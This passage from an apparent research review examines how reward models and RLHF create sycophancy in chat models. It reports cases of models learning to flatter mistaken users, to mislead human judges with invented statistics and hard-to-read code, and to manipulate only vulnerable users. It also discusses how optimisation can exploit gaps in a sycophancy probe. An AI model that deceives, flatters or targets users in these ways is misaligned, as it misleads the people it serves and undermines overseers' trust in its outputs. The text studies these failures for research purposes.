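In a more recent paper, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five stronger reward models on questions with several possible answers, taken from four collections covering common sense, mathematics and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a user's suggestion, either wrong or correct, and scored the answers again.

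A reward model that ignored the user would favor none of the wrong suggestions and all of the correct ones. The last column of the table is the rate at which the model favors correct suggestions minus the rate for wrong ones. This difference measures how much the truth of a suggestion affects whether the model favors it.

| Reward model | Favors the user's answer when it is wrong | Favors the user's answer when it is correct | Difference |
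|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | −3.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.3 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 40.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 58.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 72.2 points |

The older DeBERTa model favored the user's suggestion about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The four newer models favored correct suggestions far more often than wrong ones, so their scores contain information about truth even when the user has expressed a view. But even the best of them favored the user's wrong answer on nearly a quarter of the questions where it had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for most of these failures, but it may explain some, because a weak reward model sometimes ranks the correct answer first by luck, and the initial check cannot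 distinguish luck from knowledge.

Fein et al. and Shapira et al. both tested a reward model based on DeBERTa-v3. It favored the user's wrong answer on 63% of the questions in Fein et al., but agreeable answers had the higher average score on only about 30 to 40% of the prompts in Shapira et al. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the questions and methods differ. One likely reason for the difference is that the truthful answers in Shapira et al. included a justification, while Fein et al. compared answer options. That would match the contrast between corrections with and without explanations in the Claude 2 results.

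In these tests, reward models scored the truthful answer higher on some prompts and the agreeable answer higher on others, in proportions that depended on the reward model and on how well the correction was argued. None of the tests found that the models generally scored the two about equally, as a tie on most false-belief prompts would require.

### What general benchmarks measure

Few tests put a user's false belief in the prompt, but several general benchmarks test whether reward models can recognize correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six categories. Most categories offer one good answer and three bad ones for each prompt, so random scoring would pick the good answer 25% of the time.

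Two of the categories directly concern truth. The 475 Factuality prompts come from real users, and the researchers got some of the wrong answers by telling a model to make subtle factual errors. Two language models then judged each answer separately, and the researchers used only the labels on which both agreed. If both models made the same mistake, the wrong label would go into the benchmark.

The 102 Ties prompts have many correct answers, such as a request for a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and if the margin between the two groups exceeds the spread among the correct answers. For example, scores of 2.0 for "red", 1.7 for "green" and 0.5 for "beige" would pass, because the margin is 1.2 and the spread is 0.3. The margin requirement guards against large, arbitrary differences between equally good answers, which training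 would amplify. *VERA* (2026) counts only which answer the model selects, so its Ties results can't be compared with the published ones.

*RewardBench 2* reports that the leading model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored 84.1% overall, 84.6% on Factuality and 81.2 on Ties. The highest Factuality score among the top models was 87.2%, from a language model used as a judge. Factuality requires picking the one right answer out of four, which is harder than ordering a pair. A score of 84.6% would correspond to about 95% on pairs if the model's errors on the three wrong answers were independent, and closer to 85% if they tended to occur together.

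RM-Bench and JudgeBench make the correct answer harder to spot. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content without being affected by differences in style, and JudgeBench tests whether they can identify factually correct answers in difficult areas such as mathematics and coding. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for 21 models on these benchmarks, with many of the figures taken from earlier work. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which Fein and colleagues also tested, scored highest on every benchmark in the table below.

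| Benchmark | What makes an answer better | Eleven reward models from 2023–2024 | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, preference | The user voted for it | 59.2–64.2% | 70.6% |
| PPE, correctness | It passes an automatic check | 56.4–64.1% | 75.1% |
| RM-Bench | It is correct, despite differences in style | 64.7–72.2% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | It is correct, on difficult problems | 53.2–65.8% | 73.4% |
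| RewardBench 2 | It is the good answer, usually among four | 45.5–76.7% | 78.2% |

Reward models have clearly improved at recognizing correct answers, but Skywork-Qwen-8B still scores the wrong answer higher in about one in four of the PPE correctness pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, from March 2026, describes even top reward models as reaching only about 64% on JudgeBench, nine points below the score in the table.

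### Does preference accuracy predict correctness?

The two PPE accuracies correlate at 0.78 across all 21 models in Wang and colleagues' results. Models that predict people's votes well also tend to identify correct answers, as one would expect if people generally prefer correct answers and stronger language models do better at both tasks.

The relationship depends a good deal on a few models. Without the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models, the correlation falls to 0.56. Among the eleven reward models from 2023–2024, it is −0.13, which is effectively zero. These eleven all have similar preference accuracies, so a modest relationship could easily go undetected. Still, a developer choosing among them could not have used preference accuracy to find the one best at recognizing correct answers. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the lowest preference accuracy of the eleven (59.2%) and the highest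 correctness accuracy (64.1%).

Correctness accuracy, in turn, is an uncertain guide to how a reward model treats mistaken users. The questions behind PPE's correctness scores generally come without a user's opinion about the answer, and none of RewardBench 2's six categories isolates prompts with false beliefs. Three of the models that Fein and colleagues tested appear in the RewardBench 2 results:

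| Reward model | RewardBench 2 Factuality | Favors the user's answer when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 79.9% | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 58.3% |

The model with the lowest Factuality score favored wrong suggestions most often, but the one with the highest score did not favor them least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern. The AllenAI model shows most clearly that doing well on Factuality does not rule out favoring users' mistakes. It chose the best of four answers on three-quarters of the Factuality prompts but favored the user's mistake on more than half of the questions it could otherwise answer.

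### How an average hides the problem

Suppose a benchmark contains mostly ordinary pairs, and in 5% of pairs the truthful answer contradicts the user. A reward model orders 92% of the ordinary pairs correctly, but does no better than chance on the conflicts:

$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 89.9\%.$$

An overall accuracy of 90% looks good and doesn't show the problem. The same model's accuracy would fall only to 87.4% if it scored the agreeable answer higher in every conflict, and would rise to 92.4% if it scored the truthful answer higher every time, a difference of five points.

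On a leaderboard, other differences between models could easily hide a change of that size. Fein and colleagues report that the top five models on RewardBench 2 were only about five points apart. A developer who picked the highest-scoring model could end up with the one that did worst when users were mistaken.

Reporting accuracy on the conflicts separately would expose the problem, but a reliable figure requires enough of them. A benchmark with 2,000 pairs would contain 100 conflicts. If a model scored 50% on those, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, too wide to show whether the model slightly favored truth or agreement. Researchers often leave such margins out. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

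### Length, confidence and style

Even a test made up entirely of false-belief prompts can mislead if truthful and agreeable answers also differ in other ways that affect the score. Suppose a reward model gives the antibiotics answers these scores:

| | Confident wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Agreeable answer | 0.7 | 0.1 |

When both answers are worded with the same confidence, the truthful one scores 0.3 higher. If a test compared a hedged correction with a confident endorsement, the agreeable answer would score 0.3 higher, and the reward model would appear to favor agreement when it actually favors confidence. That preference would still matter in training if the chat model usually hedged its corrections, but the remedy would be different.

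Hedging lowers the scores that reward models give. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers without changing the rest. All five reward models tended to score a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when only the correct answer was hedged. A polite correction that begins by admitting doubt could therefore score below a confident false answer.

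A sensible reward model should give confident answers higher scores only when they are right. To test this, the researchers tried low, medium and high confidence labels on each answer and found which label scored highest. The correlation between that label and the reward model's own correctness on the question was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and almost zero for DeBERTa.

The effect of length varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 184 words, with two versions of the correct solutions, one averaging 171 words and the other 477. The DeBERTa reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually scored the correct solution higher when it was the long version. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct solution was long. Their developers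 had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and may have overcorrected.

Bare and explained corrections are hard to compare because an explanation makes an answer longer and also gives evidence that it is true. A higher score for the explained correction could reflect its length, its tone or the strength of its argument. Padding the bare correction with irrelevant text as long as the explanation would help separate these possibilities.

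Reward models can also favor the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The correlation between an answer's score and its resemblance to a given model's style averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. If one language model wrote the corrections in a test and another wrote the endorsements, the scores would reflect this bias as well as any preference for truth. Shapira and colleagues reduced this problem by having the same language model write both kinds of answer. But they acknowledge that their instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style, and they did not control for length or tone.

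### Do truth labels solve the problem?

Developers could train a reward model on labels for truth instead of preferences, but even perfect labels would not guarantee that it favored the true answer when a user states a false belief. If most users who state a belief in the training data are right, a reward model that learned only to favor agreement would still rank most of those pairs of answers correctly.

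Labels from people are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated the same answers from 0 to 4. Their ratings of correctness differed by at least two points for 42% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. The figures for helpfulness were almost the same, at 43% and 24%, so asking raters about correctness did little to reduce disagreement.

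The same researchers trained two reward models from the same language model. One learned from 569,000 answers rated on up to 19 qualities, including correctness, and the other from 273,000 pairs with ordinary preference labels. The first was 63.8% accurate on PPE correctness and the second 62.5%. This is only a rough test of whether truth labels help, because the two datasets also differ in other ways. In addition, the first model's final score averages all 19 qualities, so if they count equally, more accurate correctness labels can change it only slightly.

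Some methods replace human labels with a reward meant to measure factuality directly, for example by checking an answer against a reference source. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several and found that their rewards often depended on length or format. The factuality check in one method, KnowRL, looked up Wikipedia pages by title, but ordinary questions don't come with a title, so that part of the reward gave no useful signal. The reward in another method, FLAME, scored the original model's answers above those of the model FLAME had trained.

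FactGRPO's reward had a different weakness. It rose with the number of what the paper calls filler claims, because it weighted factuality more heavily than relevance. Under such a reward, an answer to the antibiotics prompt could score well by listing a dozen true facts about antibiotics without mentioning that they don't work on colds.

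## What happens to models trained on these ratings?

Optimising against a reward model should reduce sycophancy on prompts where the truthful answer scores higher and increase it on prompts where the agreeable answer scores higher. Best-of-N selection has behaved this way in experiments. The effects of training are harder to interpret, because training changes many things about a model at once.

### Selecting answers with a reward model

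Best-of-$N$ selection gives the cleanest test because the base policy stays the same and only the number of answers changes. Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the measured reward gap favored agreement or truth. They then drew $N$ answers to each prompt from a different language model, which had been trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As $N$ grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favored agreement and less often where it favored truth.

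This result follows partly from the test's design, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. But it wasn't guaranteed, because the gap came from answers that another model wrote under instructions to agree or to correct, while the selected answers came from a model with no such instructions. An average gap can also predict the wrong direction of change when a few answers have exceptionally high scores. The test shows that the measured gap predicts the effect of selecting among new answers, but not why the reward favored agreement on a given prompt, which could be because of an encouraging tone.

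A single overall figure could hide both effects. Suppose a model agrees with 30% of mistaken users before selection, and the reward favors agreement on 35% of prompts. If selection raises the rate to 50% on those prompts and lowers it to 15% on the rest, the overall rate falls to about 27%. Developers would see an improvement even though the model had become worse on the prompts where the reward favors agreement.

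Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects of this kind in 2023, when they selected answers with the preference model used to train Claude 2. They drew up to 32 answers per prompt from an earlier Claude model and tracked three behaviors:

- **Feedback sycophancy:** the model comments more favorably on an argument when the user says they like it.
- **Answer sycophancy:** the model's accuracy changes when the user suggests an answer.
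- **Mimicry sycophancy:** the user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model repeats the mistake without naming the right one.

Selection reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy, which suggests that optimising for human preferences does not always make a model more agreeable. Sharma and colleagues report no reduction in feedback sycophancy. One possible reason is that naming the wrong poet is a factual error, which a preference model can penalise, whereas generous comments on an argument are hard to call false.

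The researchers also repeated the selection with a modified preference model. Before each conversation, they inserted an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The original preference model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the modified one. This is good evidence that the reward caused the difference, because the candidate answers were the same and only the reward changed. The original reward reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but less than a reward from the same network could have.

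### Choosing from 4,096 sycophantic answers

Sharma and colleagues ran a harder test on the misconceptions that crowd-workers had judged. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used the Claude 2 preference model to choose one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer.

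The ideal judge could fail only when all 4,096 answers endorsed the mistake, so a truthful answer was available for about 75% of these misconceptions. The preference model selected a truthful answer for only about 25%. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where a truthful answer was available, it selected an untruthful one.

That result does not necessarily show a strong preference for agreement. If one answer in a thousand was truthful, each set of 4,096 answers contained about four truthful ones, and the rest were agreeable. If both kinds had the same distribution of scores, a truthful answer would score highest only 0.1% of the time. A preference model could therefore choose truthful answers much more often than the base policy gave them and still choose sycophantic ones in most cases. Selection did make this model's answers more truthful overall. The remaining high rate of sycophancy reflects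 the instruction to be sycophantic as well as the reward.

### What reinforcement learning did

Sharma and colleagues also found that feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Mimicry sycophancy therefore changed in opposite directions under the two methods, although both used the same preference model.

This has several possible explanations. Best-of-N compares answers to the poem prompt, so a correction can score highest there. Training adjusts the network on whatever prompts the developers chose, and few of those prompts are likely to credit a poem to the wrong poet. A habit of accepting what users say could earn high rewards on ordinary prompts, where users are mostly right, and then carry over to the poems. The two experiments also started from different models. Sharma and colleagues leave the question open, noting that the effect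 of a preference model depends on the details of the optimisation.

Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this stage of training, so earlier stages must have contributed. The researchers argue that a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out, but the sycophancy remained. This fits a reward that scores truthful and agreeable answers almost equally on many false-belief prompts, but it also fits one that favors agreement. The rise in mimicry doesn't show which is right, because answers that name no poet don't count as mimicry. The measured rate could therefore also rise if training made the model discuss the poet more often.

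Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison between two public versions of a Llama 3 model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, even though the study's three reward models gave truthful answers higher scores on most of them. But the two Llama versions came from a separate open-source project, which presumably used a different reward in training. Even with the same reward, a large effect on a minority of prompts could outweigh small effects on the rest.

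These comparisons show that sycophancy rose during training, but not which part of training caused it. To find out, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same prompts with rewards that differ only in how they score agreement. Repeating each run would also help, because two runs with the same reward can produce different results.

### A reward that could not see the evidence

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. The users in their experiment did not state beliefs, so it tested persuasion rather than sycophancy. It is still relevant to sycophancy because raters who can't tell a convincing falsehood from the truth will reward both.

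In one task, Wen and colleagues trained a language model to answer a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They used either a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena or one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward for each one that passed the problem's two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward after a pilot study found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

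They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Each judge had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, earned more for a correct verdict, and did not know whether the model had produced the output before or after training.

| | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
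| Rise in the share of outputs that judges approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that judges accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They had the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of it in three minutes.

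The trained question-answering models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotations and more coherent arguments than before. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the three to five tests judges wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the judges' mistakes.

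Wen and colleagues also trained models using actual correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This supports the view that the misleading answers came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a serious problem with the question-answering task. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so it could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but could not check it against the text.

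The language model rarely had enough of the passage either, because the code cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. A model that got every answerable question right and guessed the others would have scored only about 56%, so training was almost certain not to improve correctness. When Fluri and colleagues reran the original training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the resulting models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

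They then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance. So most of the gain required access to the full passage, at least with the newer model and prompts.

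In the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. In the second of these runs, which used the newer model and the cut passages, accuracy didn't fall, even though the reward still couldn't depend on the passage. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but it doesn't fully explain why the original model became less accurate.

Fluri and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a deliberate imitation of real raters, who often can't check long documents. The critics reply that the paper never mentioned this choice, and that developers would normally treat it as a bug. Both positions have some merit. The experiment realistically shows what happens when a reward no longer depends on whether answers are true. Training made the model more persuasive because it could improve nothing else. But the experiment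 is weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because ordinary reward models can usually see the whole conversation.

But the conversation doesn't always contain the relevant fact. For example, a user's message isn't reliable evidence of whether antibiotics cure colds. A reward model that hasn't learned the answer is in much the same position as one that isn't given the passage. How often this happens depends on how much reward models have learned, and they have learned a good deal about common misconceptions.

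Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the original human study, so we don't know whether their more accurate model was also more convincing on the 28% of questions it got wrong. They also did not retrain the programming model. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but the reward for programming still contained some information about correctness. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that a weakly informative reward can teach a model to mislead, although it rests on only ten judges.

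### Learning which users to please

Fluri and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They distinguish between feedback from paid raters, which Wen and colleagues imitated, and feedback that users give on their own conversations. One of them, Carroll, had already studied user feedback in Williams and Carroll (2024), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which used reinforcement learning to train language models on simulated users' reactions.

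The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose vulnerable users give an honest answer 3 stars and a manipulative answer 5, while other users give the honest answer 4 and the manipulative answer 1.

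| How the model behaves | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 3.98 |
| Manipulates everyone | 1.08 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 4.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.04 stars, which a developer watching that average would hardly notice. But the reward applies to each conversation separately. If the prompt reveals that the user is vulnerable, the manipulative answer earns two more stars than the honest one. In the idealised theory of training, this gap has the same effect however rare such users are. In practice, rarity slows learning because the model sees fewer examples, but Williams and Carroll's result shows that a model can learn targeting even when only 2% of users are vulnerable.

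The same reasoning applies to sycophancy. Some people who believe that antibiotics cure colds would thank a chatbot for correcting them, and others would be annoyed. If the wording of a message reveals which kind of user wrote it, training on ratings can teach a model to correct the first kind and agree with the second. A test with neutral, polite prompts would then detect very little sycophancy.

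This design can establish cause within the simulation because the researchers controlled how users reacted. For the same reason, it can't measure how many real users reward deception, or how clearly their writing shows that they do.

### Training on hearts from real users

Han and colleagues tested the effect on real users at Meta. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance of receiving a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, and the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

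| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the largest increase was roughly 280 extra hearts per million messages. The two models trained for hearts were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, probably because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation. The rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

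Of the reinforcement learning experiments described here, this one is the best designed to measure how a satisfaction signal affects real users. The models differed only in one weight, and users were assigned to them at random. But there was only one training run for each weight, and the live test measured hearts rather than truth, so we can't tell from it whether the more popular models corrected fewer mistaken users.

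There is some reason to suspect the heart signal would not have helped. Han and colleagues read through messages with hearts and found that many were factual answers that users apparently thought were correct. Yet the reward model they trained on those hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. On the antibiotics prompt, such a model would probably score the two answers by their warmth, so any pressure towards the truth would have to come from the helpfulness reward.

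Adding hearts also reduces the influence of the helpfulness reward. Helpfulness made up 70% of the total weight in the baseline, but about 54% (0.7 out of 1.3) in the version with the most weight on hearts. Han and colleagues describe this trade-off as objectives sharing a fixed budget of optimisation. A satisfaction signal could therefore increase sycophancy even if it didn't favor agreement, by diluting another signal that favored truth.

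### The GPT‑4o update

OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT‑4o within days of releasing it, after users complained of flattery and uncritical approval. The company explained that a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its second account, OpenAI added that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers, which probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

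Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The live trial could not have been expected to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the update had trained the model to get. If users rate an agreeable answer as highly as a truthful one, neither the reward nor a trial based on their ratings can distinguish the two.

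The episode is important because it involved a widely used product, but it is weak evidence about the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI wrote that changes which had each looked beneficial might together have made the model more sycophantic. Neither of its accounts includes results from training the same model without the thumbs signal. Han and colleagues ran such a comparison for hearts but did not measure sycophancy. An experiment could do both by training matching models with and without users' ratings and counting how often each corrected a user who was wrong.

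OpenAI responded mainly by changing how it decides what to release. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when live trial results looked good. It also promised to adjust its training methods to reduce sycophancy. The new evaluations can reveal that a model agrees with mistaken users, but only on prompts where OpenAI already knows the user is wrong.

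## Can the reward be corrected without checking the facts?

Checking every claim users make is slow and sometimes impossible, so researchers have tried to correct the reward using information developers already have. Developers can penalize agreement, measure how the reward changes with the user's opinion, instruct the reward model to favor truthfulness, or compare many answers from the same model. Any of these can make a model agree less, but whether it also becomes more truthful depends on what the reward model or the chat model has already learned.

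### How large should a penalty on agreement be?

Shapira and colleagues set a modest goal, which is that training should not make a model agree with mistaken users more often than the base policy did. Many policies meet this condition, so they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that developers can reach it by running the same training with a corrected reward:

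$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y).$$

As before, $A$ is 1 for an agreeable answer and 0 for a truthful one, and $\lambda$ is now the size of the penalty. The penalty multiplies the weight $e^{\beta r}$ of every agreeable answer by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so the average weight of these answers falls from $m_A$ to $e^{-\beta\lambda}m_A$. Training leaves the odds unchanged when this equals $m_T$, the average for truthful answers. Solving for $\lambda$ gives

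$$\lambda^{*}(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_A}{m_T}\right\}.$$

If training would already make agreement rarer on a prompt, the formula sets the penalty to zero and keeps the improvement.

In the example where 55% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, the penalty is about 0.20 at every $\beta$. With the penalty, the trained model agrees half the time, as the base policy did. Without it, the model would agree 88% of the time at $\beta = 10$. The penalty prevents training from making the model more sycophantic, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model started with. If the base policy had agreed with 90% of mistaken users, the corrected model would still agree with 90% of them. The reward still ranks agreeable answers against each other and corrections against each other, so training can favor a clear correction over a confusing one.

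When scores vary within a group, the right penalty depends on $\beta$. Suppose again that every truthful answer scores 1, while half the agreeable answers score 0 and half score 2. The reward gap is zero, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.93 at $\beta = 10$.

Developers could also choose a larger penalty. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.50 would reduce agreement to about 5% at $\beta = 10$. However, a larger penalty favors every answer that disagrees with the user, including wrong ones. If a user thinks that 18 − 12 is 5, the penalty raises the odds of 7 over 5 by the same factor as the odds of 6 over 5.

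Shapira and colleagues note that calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take too much computation at scale and might not generalize to new prompts. They therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement at its original level. Agreement on individual prompts can still change a lot. Suppose the reward for agreeing is 0.40 higher than for disagreeing on one prompt and the same on another, and the base policy agrees half the time on both. A shared penalty of 0.20 keeps the average at 50%, but at $\beta = 10$ the model agrees 88% of the time on the first prompt and 12% on the second.

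### Someone must know which users are wrong

The correction applies only to prompts where the user's belief is false, so developers must identify those prompts to use it. For a yes-or-no question, that requires knowing the true answer, which they could then reward directly.

Penalising agreement on every prompt would avoid this requirement, but it could greatly reduce accuracy. Suppose the base policy gives the true answer 80% of the time, nine in ten users who state a belief are right, and the original reward gives true and false answers the same score. With $\beta = 10$, a penalty of 0.20 raises accuracy to 97% when the user is wrong and lowers it to 35% when the user is right. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 41%.

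Penalizing agreement on every prompt works much better if the reward contains an equal bonus for agreement on every prompt, because the two cancel. Under the earlier rule, which gives one point for truth and one for agreement, subtracting a point for agreement leaves a reward for truth alone. Developers would need to know which answers agree with the user and how large the bonus is, but not which answers are true.

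### Finding agreement inside the reward model

Agreement is hard to detect because an answer can endorse a belief without stating it. Shapira and colleagues suggest detecting it with a language model judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations. They did not test their correction in training, but they cite an earlier experiment with a similar penalty.

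In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a probe on the activations of a reward model as it read answers. The probe gives sycophantic answers a positive score and others a negative one. They subtracted a multiple of this score from the reward, choosing the multiple so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward.

The researchers trained the probe on about 400 examples. Some were opinion questions, for which they labelled the answer that agreed with the user sycophantic. A probe trained only on these would penalise any agreement, even with a user who says that the earth is round. They therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only when it and the user were both wrong. Labelling these examples required the correct answers, so the method still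 relies on known facts in the probe's training data. The researchers hope that a few easy facts will teach the probe to recognise agreement with false claims in general.

The finished probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. It also gave higher average scores to sycophantic answers on political questions, which were not in its training data.

The main test used feedback on 300 poems. For each poem, a chat model gave feedback to a user who liked it, a user who disliked it and a user who expressed no view. GPT-4 judged whether each of the first two responses was more positive than the third. The "positivity gap" is how often it was when the user liked the poem, minus how often it was when the user disliked it. For Starling-LM, a public chat model, the two rates were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 percentage points.

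Papadatos and Freedman used best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers. With the UltraRM reward model, the gap widened as $N$ grew under the original reward and narrowed under the penalised one. With Starling-RM, the original reward narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further.

This is good evidence that the penalty made feedback depend less on the user's opinion. It is weaker evidence about truth, because poems have no correct evaluation and a model that praised every poem equally would have no gap. The probe may also have learned to detect tone, since in its poem examples the sycophantic feedback was positive or negative to match the user, while the other feedback was neutral. The penalty could therefore have worked partly by discouraging strong opinions.

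The larger risk is that optimisation will select answers the detector misses. Suppose half of all answers endorse the user's mistake and the detector misses 2% of those. Suppose also that the reward heavily penalises the endorsements the detector catches, but scores a missed one above every truthful answer. One answer in a hundred is then a missed endorsement, but best-of-N selection returns one 28% of the time with 32 draws and 63% of the time with a hundred. In both cases, the detector would register almost no agreement with the mistake among the selected answers. Reinforcement learning could exploit such errors further, because it can make the kind of answer the detector misses more common. Papadatos and Freedman did not test reinforcement learning, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

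### Changing what the user believes

Developers can measure the bonus for agreement by keeping the answer fixed and changing the user's opinion. Under the rule of one point for truth and one for agreement, the antibiotics answers receive these rewards:

| | The user believes that antibiotics cure colds | The user believes that they do not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Antibiotics won't help" | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.5 |
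| "Antibiotics will help" | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.5 |

Each answer gets a one-point bonus when the user agrees with it. Averaging over the two opinions gives both answers half a point for agreement, so the remaining difference comes from truth. This removes the tie on the false-belief prompt without anyone checking the facts.

The information about which answer was true came from the raters, who gave true answers an extra point. If they had known nothing about colds, the averages would have been equal. If they had shared the user's misconception, they would have given the extra point to the false answer, and it would have had the higher average. Averaging over opposite beliefs therefore removes a preference for pleasing the user but keeps any mistake that raters make regardless of who is asking. The method also assumes that agreement earns the same bonus for both opinions. If people who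 believe a myth are especially pleased to have it confirmed, averaging won't fully remove the preference for pleasing the user.

A simpler approach is to hide the user's opinion from the reward model and have it score answers to a neutral version of the question. Tests by Fein and colleagues suggest that this could help, because a user's wrong suggestion often made reward models favor an answer that they otherwise ranked below the correct one. It would not fix errors that a reward model made even without a suggestion. The reward model also could not give an answer credit for explaining the user's mistake, because the neutral question would not include that mistake.

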